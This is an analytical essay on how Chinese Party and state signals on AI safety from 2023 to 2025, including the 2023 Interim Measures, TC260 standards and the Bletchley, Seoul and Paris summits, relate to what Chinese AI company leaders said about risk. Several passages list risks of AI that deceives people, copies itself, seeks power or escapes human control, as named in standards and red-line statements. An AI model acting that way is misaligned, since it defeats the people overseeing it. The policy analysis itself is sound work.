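# Official Chinese signals on AI safety, 2023 to 2025, and what company leaders then said about risk

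## How official signals reach Chinese companies, and what counts as talk about AI risk

Between 2023 and 2025, the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government wrote AI safety into regulations, decisions and plans. Much of this material concerns chatbots that produce politically forbidden content, but some of it touches on the larger worry that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. A few leaders of Chinese AI companies spoke publicly about dangers on that scale in those years, though business leaders as a group were less vocal than the country's scientists. The official texts may have made the subject safe to raise, but stronger models and foreign summits in the same period could also have influenced both officials and executives.

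An official signal is a public text or act of the Party or state that shows officials and firms what is now a priority or safe to say. The Party stands above the government. The Party's Politburo has 24 senior leaders, and a smaller Standing Committee under the General Secretary, Xi Jinping, makes the day-to-day decisions. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries.

Few signals reach a company as a direct order. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the usual route in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). The Party airs its priorities in state-run media. When a prominent outlet highlights a problem, lower-level regulators may turn to it, and businesses may push further into an industry or leave it. For example, after a backlash against the news app Toutiao, state media were discussing recommendation algorithms well before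 regulators published draft rules on them in August 2021. Xi sets the overall direction but, as far as Sheehan can tell, does not write AI rules. Mid-level officials, academics and the companies' own policy researchers do much of the remaining work. Companies also influence regulators. Chinese technology firms persuaded them to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis".

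### Ranking the signals

Snape, in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, calls the report to the Party Congress arguably the most important of all Party documents. The latest one dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so the highest-ranking text for AI safety is the next kind down, the decision of a plenum. A plenum is a closed meeting of the whole Central Committee, the body from which the Politburo is drawn. Its documents combine earlier guidelines and tasks into a baseline directive for the entire Party, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Quántǐ Huìyì*. The directive binds Party organisations and the officials who run ministries, but it creates no legal duty for companies, which have to wait to see how the ministries interpret it. Companies also can't always tell which ministry is in charge. Sheehan reports in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*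 that after ChatGPT the leadership gave the state planning agency, the NDRC, the job of coordinating AI policy but did not make this public.

The next signal is the readout of a Politburo study session. An expert lectures the Politburo, the General Secretary closes with a speech, and state media publish a summary, which is the readout. The Center for Strategic Translation holds that the leadership picks topics partly to show cadres across the country what matters. Preparation can take months and as many as three rehearsals, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, so the wording is deliberate. Sessions mostly formalize and publicize a view the leader already holds, and they bind nobody by themselves. But ministries can cite them later in policy, as the industry ministry did in 2021 when it quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. Given that two-year lag, a signal's effect may not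 show within weeks.

The weight of a leader's speech or personal initiative depends on who is speaking and to whom. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay "always under human control", but this was soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023, Xi put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for other countries, which made them a position of the top leadership. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) traces this change. Officials and diplomats could now repeat the line without risk. It is less clear whether a chief executive in China would feel as safe repeating it, because the Initiative was written for foreign governments.

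A ministry regulation ranks below the plenum decision politically but affects companies sooner. The Library of Congress (2020) counts ministries' rules among the documents that have the force of law. Under the *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), ministries must follow the Party's policies and decisions when they draft rules, and they may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in law or a State Council order. Ministry rules can therefore turn political priorities into legal duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, is the most important ministry-level body here. A company's lawyers would probably give its regulations the highest priority, well ahead of the plenum decision.

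They would rank certain standards close behind. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) distinguishes between mandatory national standards, recommended ones, and technical documents that fill a gap until a standard exists. Formally, only the mandatory standards are binding, but in practice the distinction is less clear. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, but it contains the safety assessment that a provider should complete and submit when it files a service with regulators. It rules out any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", and it lists 31 risks to test for. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu, SenseTime and Ant Group all helped to draft it, so staff at these firms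 who cite the requirements may be citing their own colleagues' work.

Conference declarations come last. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan points out that Beijing had other reasons to attend, including a fear of being excluded from international rule-making. Diplomats follow up on such declarations. A company can learn from one, at most, that talk of catastrophic risk does not contradict foreign policy.

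### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, defines the English word "safety" as protection against broadly harmful consequences of an AI system, through accident or misuse, and "security" as protection of the system against attack and compromise. In Chinese political usage, *anquan* also covers data, censorship and the stability of the regime.

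Senior Party leaders have for years said that China should "ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable," and *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An engineer could take the phrase to mean that the system behaves as its makers intend and that people can stop it, while a security official could take it to mean that China controls the technology and that no foreign power can cut it off or tamper with it. Sheehan judged from context that the older uses had the security official's meaning. TC260 used "security" in its own English title for the 2024 requirements, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used "safety" in its translation.

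Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that foreigners too often choose the flattering interpretation. Colville has a good case, because the CAC standards Colville examined require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put violations of "core socialist values" first on the list of risks. A company that boasts of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs, may be checking whether its chatbot gives politically acceptable answers about Taiwan. The same dispute surrounds the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies endorsed in December 2024.

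The political reading of *anquan* does not cover everything either. The TC260 requirements of February 2024 also ask providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to its possible use in making biological or chemical weapons. Zhou, Ng and Tse note that no concrete measures follow from that clause, but it appears in a document that companies have to read. It is therefore sensible to judge an executive's statement by the harm the executive names, and not to count the word *anquan* alone as talk about AI risk.

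### Four levels of corporate speech

Compliance wording, the lowest level, restates legal duties such as content control, data protection and filing. For example, in April 2024 Baidu's security team published an article on red-teaming that dealt mainly with content security and referred to China's regulations and standards on generative AI.

The second level is misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. The same Baidu article briefly covers this level when it discusses how testers probed GPT-4 for help with biological weapons. This is a weak example because GPT-4 is OpenAI's model, but it shows that one text can address two levels.

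The third level covers social harms such as job loss. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, predicted in 2024 that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, and wondered what would be left for people to do. This example comes from Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* It is not corporate speech, because Huang heads a state-backed non-profit laboratory.

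The fourth category is loss of control or extinction. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, signed a statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement named five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. Replication and power seeking concern control in the full sense, while weapons development and cyberattacks fall under misuse.

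These levels sort statements by the kind of harm, not by how often a leader speaks. Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) comes closer to recording frequency when it notes that OpenAI's leadership "sometimes" talks about extreme risks. The levels also don't rank statements by how much courage they take. According to the same indicator, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta takes bioweapons seriously but puts deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks". In China, the third level may well be more delicate than the fourth, because unemployment is a live political issue and rogue AI has not become one so far.

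When a company repeats TC260's clause about AI that copies itself, the statement is hard to classify because its content is fourth-level but it comes from compliance. It needs both labels. Otherwise, a company that repeats a standard will look as frank as one whose chief executive volunteers a fear.

### Who has leeway

Executives had reasons to be careful by 2023. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had largely kept a low profile since officials derailed the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). Financial Advisor reported that officials advised Wang Xing, chairman of the delivery company Meituan, to keep a low profile too after he posted an ancient poem that some read as criticism of the government. Wang posted nothing publicly on social media in 2022, according to Deng in the *South China Morning Post*.

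Scientists work under looser limits. Logogram observes that intellectuals have "considerable leeway" to comment on their own fields where top-level policy has not yet settled, provided they stay within the fuzzy bounds of acceptable discourse. This leeway probably does not extend to people who run companies. Academics sit on the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them. According to Sheehan, Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. They also have more to lose than academics, because their companies cannot legally launch a model without first filing it with the CAC.

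Some people at Chinese companies spoke about AI risk anyway. Zhang Peng signed the red lines, and so did Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, though Li signed in a personal capacity rather than for the company. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, backed a minimum share of staff or funding for safety. Alibaba and Tencent published reports in December 2023 and January 2024 that discussed the safety of advanced models at some length; Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier report on this from a major company. So executives have some leeway, but the known cases are few, and none involves a founder of a big internet platform.

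If Logogram is right that people have the most leeway while the leadership is undecided, a signal that settles the matter could narrow what they say by giving them a script. The same signal might also open up debate for cautious people, who would gain a safe subject, while somewhat limiting those who already spoke freely.

### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations compete, and they differ on when executives should speak, in what words, and which of them should do it.

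| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission: the signal made the subject safe | Quiet executives begin after the signal | Their own words, naming harms beyond legal duties | Serving chief executives and founders, at home as well as abroad |
| Compliance: firms repeat what the rules require | Close to a new rule, standard or filing | Official phrases, nearly verbatim | Company accounts, legal and security teams |
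| Common cause: something else moved both sides | Officials and executives shift together after a new model or a summit, sometimes executives first | Terms from scientific or foreign texts | People with foreign contacts, while executives abroad shift too |
| No effect | No change around the signal | The same as before | The same few people as before |

The wording column is based on the use of set phrases, or *tifa*, in Chinese politics. RAND explains that Party media repeat these phrases word for word, and that leaders claim nobody can rephrase them without changing the underlying judgment. An executive who only recites a *tifa* is complying, but one who then adds a fear of their own may be using the phrase as political cover, which would be evidence that official signals gave executives permission to speak about risk.

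Permission and common cause are much harder to separate. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross, and two months later Zhang Peng signed a list of red lines in Beijing. Li may have made the phrase safe to use, or both men may have drawn on the same international discussion among scientists. The second explanation is simpler, because the scientists convened the meeting where Zhang signed. Finding a speaker without foreign contacts would not settle the question either, at least by 2026, because that person could have learned of Western warnings from mainland media. That year, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found urgent and credible summaries of those warnings there. Statistical tests help only where signals and foreign events fall on clearly different dates.

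The best evidence that a signal gave permission to speak would be a founder who had never mentioned loss of control raising it in Chinese, before a domestic audience, soon after the signal and with no summit or major model release nearby. Continued silence would be weaker evidence against permission than it seems, because an executive may be worried about AI and still not believe that the signal covers them. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to control rather than consent.

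## The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI and the language of compliance

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's first rules written for products like ChatGPT, took effect on 15 August 2023. They were the hardest official signal of the period for companies to ignore, because companies could not release a chatbot to the public unless it complied. If companies learn how to talk about AI from official texts, their statements over the following year should reflect this.

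The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released a draft of the measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* notes that companies and lawyers also discussed the draft in public. The final version came out on 13 July, according to Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) list seven issuing bodies. The other six are the planning agency NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The NDRC and the science and industry ministries are responsible for promoting technology, which may partly explain why the final text is milder than the draft.

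### From the April draft to the July text

The differences are easiest to see by reading the draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), alongside the final version, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers research and development | Exempts work not offered to the mainland public |
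| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Assessment and filing | Before any public service | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Removal, correction and a report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine of its own, but regulators can suspend the service |
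| Abuse by users | Lists spam, malicious posting and malicious software | Refers only to "illegal activities" |

The accuracy rule was probably the hardest for companies to meet, because language models make things up and no developer could have promised that every answer would be true. The research exemption also mattered, although the draft may have been narrower than its English translation suggests, since the Chinese sentence could be read to cover only development that leads to a public service. *The State of AI Safety in China* attributes the softening to industry feedback and interprets it as a sign that the government wanted stronger models. It adds that compliance still costs companies more under these rules than in most other countries.

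The final text kept the content duties almost unchanged. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. They must also prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation. Article 9 gives providers the responsibilities of an online content producer, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's output much as a publisher would be.

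Neither version mentions a system that people can no longer control or one that helps someone build a weapon. Terrorism appears only as something a chatbot must not promote. The draft's reference to malicious software came closest to addressing the misuse of a capable model, but the July version omits it.

### What a company had to do to launch a chatbot

*生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, calls the security assessment and the algorithm filing the core requirements for generative AI products. It also reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The operator told developers that they lacked a licence required under China's earlier rules on deep synthesis.

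The Measures deal with assessment and filing in a single article and leave the details to other rules. The first companies therefore prepared their files before the detailed tests existed. TC260 published these tests on 29 February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements*, document TC260-003. From then on, the route to a launch looked roughly like this:

1. **Check the scope.** A model for internal use or research needs no filing. A company that builds its service on another firm's foundation model has to choose one that is already on file with the regulator.
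2. **Clean the training data.** Staff inspect at least 4,000 random items by hand, and 96% must be free of the 31 listed risks. Software then helps to check at least a tenth of the whole collection, where the pass mark is 98%.
3. **Build the test material.** This includes a list of some 10,000 sensitive keywords, the bank of 2,000 test questions, and two further banks of about 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".
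4. **Run the tests.** Human reviewers judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Checks by keyword and by an automatic classifier have the same pass mark. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.
5. **Write the report.** For every provision, the company enters "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and explains why, with supporting evidence for each "conforms".
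6. **Sign it.** If the company did the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the legal review.
7. **File it and wait.** The Measures call the procedure a filing, but TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023) described it as a licence, and companies waited for approval before they opened.
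8. **Keep monitoring.** After launch, the company has to take complaints, watch for forbidden output and assess the model again after major updates. It must act, for instance by suspending service, against a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The fourth step makes it harder for a model to pass by refusing everything sensitive, but a model can still avoid particular subjects. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989. The model suggested changing the topic both times, but gave a detailed answer about Donald Trump.

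Many companies have been through this process. Regulators had registered at least 117 generative AI products by March 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024) reports a CAC vice minister's announcement that the count was above 180 by August, with 564 million registered users. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) reports that Beijing had over 200 registered models in January 2026, 30% of the national total, which implies more than 650 nationwide. For people at all these companies, a "safety assessment" meant paperwork that was nearly all about content and data.

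### The clause on deception and self-replication

Chapter 4 of TC260-003 contains a clause on long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and biological weapons, and its wording is mandatory ("shall"). But the assessment in chapter 9 covers only chapters 5 to 8, so companies don't have to report on these risks. None of the 31 risks in the appendix corresponds to the clause either. In practice, a provider could ignore it and still be assessed as fully meeting the requirements.

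Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI argued in *AI Policy in China* (2024) that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to add a test for that risk to the self-assessment. This seems realistic, because companies already have staff who build question banks and measure pass rates. The regulators would need to decide what counts as a dangerous answer and who is qualified to judge it.

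TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, and the first draft, in May 2024, left out the long-term risks. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, also omits them. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, lists the same 31 risks and has no chapter of general provisions where a clause on long-term risks could go. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but AI Safety in China (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that companies treat it as a requirement when they register.

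TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document from September 2024, discussed uncontrollable AI at length, which suggests the committee had not lost interest in the subject. It may have kept the testable duties in one text and the broader worries in another. Even so, the subject no longer appeared in the document that companies' compliance staff had to work through.

### What companies said

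The first eight models, from Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu, MiniMax and two research institutes, opened to the public on 31 August 2023. Yicai's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* reported that Alibaba and iFlytek had also applied. At the launch, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, talked about the product rather than the new rules. According to Li Panpan of the trade outlet JW Insights, Robin Li looked forward to "massive, valuable, real-world human feedback" from hundreds of millions of users. This remark fits none of the four levels. Experts quoted by China Daily (2023) welcomed the approvals as a step towards commercialisation, while DW's *China* (2023) covered the censorship for foreign readers.

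Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, spoke about risk more often, and his remarks span the whole period. In March 2023 he rejected the open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) reports his view that not developing such models would be the biggest security risk. *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (Global Times, 2023) reports that he also said the potential risks of a GPT-5 would not affect China's work. He made these remarks twelve days before the CAC published the draft Measures, so he cannot have taken the argument from them.

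The science minister, Yin Hejun, later made a similar argument in an essay for a magazine overseen by the CAC. He wrote that "development is the greatest security", according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, but also wanted equal emphasis on development and governance. At the annual session of the legislature in March 2024, iFlytek's chairman called for a national plan to develop artificial general intelligence, according to an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China*. His proposal shows what one company leader thought worth asking of the government that spring, though it is not a statement that falling behind is dangerous.

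By June 2023, between the draft and the final text, Zhou sounded more careful. At a conference in Shandong he listed data security and the trustworthiness of content among the weaknesses of public models, according to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023). This is compliance wording, the first level. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reported that he also said large models should not cause mass layoffs, a social harm that belongs to the third level. It also reported that he used the official phrase "safe and controllable" in his own sense, to mean that a model should remain an assistant and human will should play the key part in decisions. That comes close to the fourth level, but Zhou named no harm that would follow if people lost this role. The remark also supported his case for specialised models that companies could use as a "copilot".

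He went further in March 2024. 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, a company post that reprints press interviews, presents him as a member of the top political advisory body who wants the state to regulate AI security. He warned of "significant dangers" in the technology, its content and its ethics, and mentioned deepfake fraud, which is misuse, the second level. The Measures may have encouraged him, but he was already outspoken, and his company sells security, which gives him a commercial reason to call for regulation whatever the leadership has signalled.

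Written material from companies was more varied than speeches. These are the main examples from December 2023 to May 2024, all described in *The State of AI Safety in China*:

- Tencent's report gave a full chapter to value alignment, meaning the effort to make models act on human values. It cited the resources OpenAI had set aside for "superalignment", which is research on controlling systems much more capable than people. This is the closest any of the big platforms came to the fourth level, and the vocabulary was American.
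- Alibaba's report covered robustness, human values and watermarking. These are mostly remedies. Without a named harm, they are hard to place at any level.
- A senior vice president of Ant Group, Ni Xingjun, claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large-model team worked on ethics. Nobody outside the company could verify this, and "ethics" can easily mean content control. It is best counted as compliance wording.
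- Zhipu's paper on its ChatGLM models defined safety in terms of harmful or toxic content and content that could provoke controversy. This is the first level, and the part about controversy fits the Chinese rules well.
- DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named alignment with human values as the ultimate goal, but reported no results on any safety benchmark.

Baidu's red-teaming article appeared two months after the TC260 clause on biological weapons, but its example of biological misuse came from GPT-4.

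Staff from Chinese companies also addressed a wider set of dangers when they worked with foreigners. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body, published two standards on testing AI. Employees of Baidu, iFlytek, Ant and Tencent helped write or review them, as did people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One standard contains five tests for "excessive agency", in which a system does more than its users intended, although no Chinese filing rule required such a test.

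SenseTime and Baichuan both helped to draft TC260-003 but are missing from these examples. Their absence is weak evidence that they were silent on safety, because public statements are a small sample of what people at these firms wrote about it. Companies send their assessment reports to regulators, and *The State of AI Safety in China* calls their internal ethics and governance work largely a black box.

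### A script for documents more than for leaders

There is little support here for the permission explanation. No leader of a large platform began to talk about catastrophic risk after July 2023 in a way that can be traced to the Measures, which contain nothing quotable on the subject. Tencent and Alibaba published their reports within six months of the Measures taking effect, but Britain's Bletchley summit took place in between, and Tencent's references to OpenAI suggest that foreign research was the more likely influence.

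The compliance explanation fits the evidence better, but only partly. Official categories appear in papers and technical articles, which specialists write and regulators may read. They are much less evident in what Robin Li told the public at the launch. Even in the papers, the rules' influence is easy to overstate, because Western developers also worried about toxic output in those years. The clearest sign of that influence is that Zhipu's definition of safety includes content that is merely controversial.

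The rules also probably did not replace an earlier, franker conversation, because companies had said little about catastrophic risk before the summer of 2023. Zhou began by dismissing the worry, and the Alibaba and Tencent reports had no known predecessors.

Fear of the words themselves does not explain the silence well either, since a state newspaper could print them. In August 2023, six days before the Measures took effect, an internet security conference opened in Beijing. *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局* (马, 2023) covered it in the Party-run Global Times, under an editor's note warning that generative AI, once out of control, could bring devastating disaster to human society. In his remarks there, Shang Bing, who heads the Internet Society of China, kept to data leaks, false information and algorithmic discrimination, the harms for which the Measures give somebody a legal duty. An industry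 leader who spoke of catastrophe, unlike a journalist, might have invited the question of what the industry was doing about it.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai by visitors from the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Three years after the Interim Measures, Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading Chinese labs still "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation" and not as a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, and developers already considered the existing rules a burden. Several also argued that American limits on chip exports left them with less computing power for safety tests. This may be true, but it also suited them to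 say so to an American visitor.

Graylin's account rests on private conversations with people he does not name. His co-author Paul Triolo left the same conference more hopeful than Graylin. Triolo thinks Chinese ideas about AI safety have changed a great deal since 2025, and his best example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The two accounts are compatible because the laboratory is a government-supported research institution, while Graylin was writing mainly about commercial developers. Triolo also sees little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to examine a company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

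## International summits from Bletchley to Paris as a rival cause of company statements

The Tencent and Alibaba reports came out within three months of the Bletchley summit, so foreign meetings are the main alternative to Beijing's domestic signals as an explanation for what Chinese companies said about catastrophic risk. Governments held three AI summits in this period, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The two explanations are hard to separate because Chinese officials attended all three summits, and when Beijing signed a summit text, the signing was both a foreign event and an official signal.

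### What Beijing signed and whom it sent

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, twelve days before the Bletchley summit opened. In the passages quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo in which the American non-profit collects hopeful statements, China supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI and encourages the use of AI technology to prevent AI risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the timing follows a pattern. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he argues that Beijing often launches its own project, in Party language, before it joins a foreign effort, because an idea needs Chinese roots to last in Chinese politics. If he is right, the summit partly explains the Initiative.

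The summits do not explain everything Chinese diplomats said. In July 2023, more than three months before Bletchley, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button.

The table shows what governments agreed at each summit and how China took part.

| Summit | Who represented China | What governments agreed | Did China sign? |
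|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A vice minister | A declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Officials whom the British and Japanese records do not name | A ministerial statement on developing shared thresholds for severe risks | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, as Xi Jinping's special representative | A statement mainly about developing AI, with safety and trust as conditions | Yes |

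The ranks at Bletchley and Paris come from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the Seoul hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as the British had done the year before. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person. But China did not join the 27 countries and the European Union in signing the ministerial statement.

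China thus sent its most senior delegate to the summit that dealt least with catastrophic risk, and did not sign the text that addressed that risk most concretely. The difference in rank may have little to do with the summits' subject matter, since other things had changed by the time of Paris, including the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Still, an executive who looked to the diplomats for guidance would have learned that Beijing accepted the word "catastrophic" in a general declaration, but would have seen no sign that it also accepted thresholds.

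### What companies promised in Seoul

Thresholds were the core of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers met. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of its most advanced models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
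2. Define thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them and give specific examples.
3. Monitor how close a model comes to a threshold.
4. Set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

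In practice a threshold usually describes something a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives examples such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and replicating autonomously. China's filing rules can also stop a launch, but because of forbidden answers or unclean training data. Under the Seoul commitments, a company might have to abandon a model because of its capabilities even if its answers were acceptable.

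The promises were voluntary and left companies some leeway. They cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders could argue that they don't yet apply to it. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, though they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home government. They should take their home government's views on thresholds into account "as appropriate", so a Chinese company could sign and still give Beijing a say in its thresholds.

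### One Chinese signatory, then three

Published accounts differ on how many Chinese companies signed, though each was correct when written. Singer counted one in January 2025, and Concordia AI counted three in its newsletter on the first quarter of that year.

The UK government's announcement of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists 16 companies, of which only Zhipu, the Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai, is Chinese. AGORA's copy from September 2024 has the same 16. The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the UK government added more organisations on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported the same day that the newcomers were MiniMax and 01.AI from China and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. The list changed three days before the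 Paris summit opened, although some accounts say the two Chinese companies signed at the summit itself.

The number of Chinese signatories has probably stayed at three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, records that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by mid-2026.

Other companies could have joined at the start. According to Singer, the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and he does not think those that stayed away necessarily lacked interest. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shows that Tencent took part in the ministers' sessions, but its name never appeared on the list of signatories. All three Chinese signatories are start-ups. Tencent, Alibaba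 and Baidu signed nothing of this kind until December 2024, when an industry body guided by a Chinese ministry offered them a domestic pledge.

This split suggests that the summits do not fully explain the company statements, because the large platforms knew about the foreign pledge and waited for a Chinese one. But they may have preferred the Chinese pledge for its content, since it contains no thresholds at which a company has to stop.

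### The frameworks that did not appear

MiniMax and 01.AI signed on a Friday, and the deadline for publishing a framework was the summit that began the following Monday. Both companies missed the deadline, as did Zhipu, which had had almost nine months.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published full frameworks. By December 2025, twelve of the 20 had done so, none of them Chinese. IBM and Samsung had published something less than a full framework. The six that had published nothing were the three Chinese companies, Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The failure to publish is therefore not unique to China, but the signatories from other countries have a much better record, with twelve of 17 having published full frameworks.

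Zhipu, however, told a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that its framework was published and that implementation was in progress. METR still listed it among the companies without one that December, and the 2026 index, for which Zhipu answered another survey, also records the framework as unpublished. Zhipu may have meant a Chinese document that foreign trackers don't count, though it could have pointed to that document in the second survey.

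Elsewhere in the survey, Zhipu reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI and xAI reported no such policy. It also reported an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. Zhipu said that before releasing its latest flagship model, it had tested what the model could do after extra training on dangerous tasks in five areas: biological, chemical, persuasion, cyber-offence and "political". Zhipu added "political", which was not on the form, and left out "deceptive alignment / autonomy", the option closest to loss of control. Even when addressing a foreign non-profit, then, the company combined misuse with something that looks like China's content rules.

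### Whether Bletchley had already given cover

Zhipu signed the Seoul summit's AI safety commitments about two months before the Third Plenum of July 2024 put AI safety into a decision of the Party's Central Committee, so the decision cannot have prompted the signature. Chinese scientists were also showing enthusiasm before the decision. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute.

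A defender of the permission explanation can reasonably reply that the signal came before the Seoul summit. Beijing had endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley six months earlier, and Premier Li Qiang had spoken of red lines at Davos in January 2024. Zhipu needs Chinese regulators' approval to launch its products, so it would have been reckless to sign a pledge backed by foreign governments if it expected those regulators to resent it. Zhipu may well have asked someone first, though there is no public evidence either way.

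But Bletchley would have applied equally to every Chinese company, and only Zhipu signed the company commitments at Seoul. Zhipu also promised more than Beijing had accepted. On 21 May it promised to define thresholds for severe risks. The ministers' statement of 22 May commits governments to work on thresholds of this kind, for risks such as AI helping with chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that China attended the meetings but was not part of the agreement.

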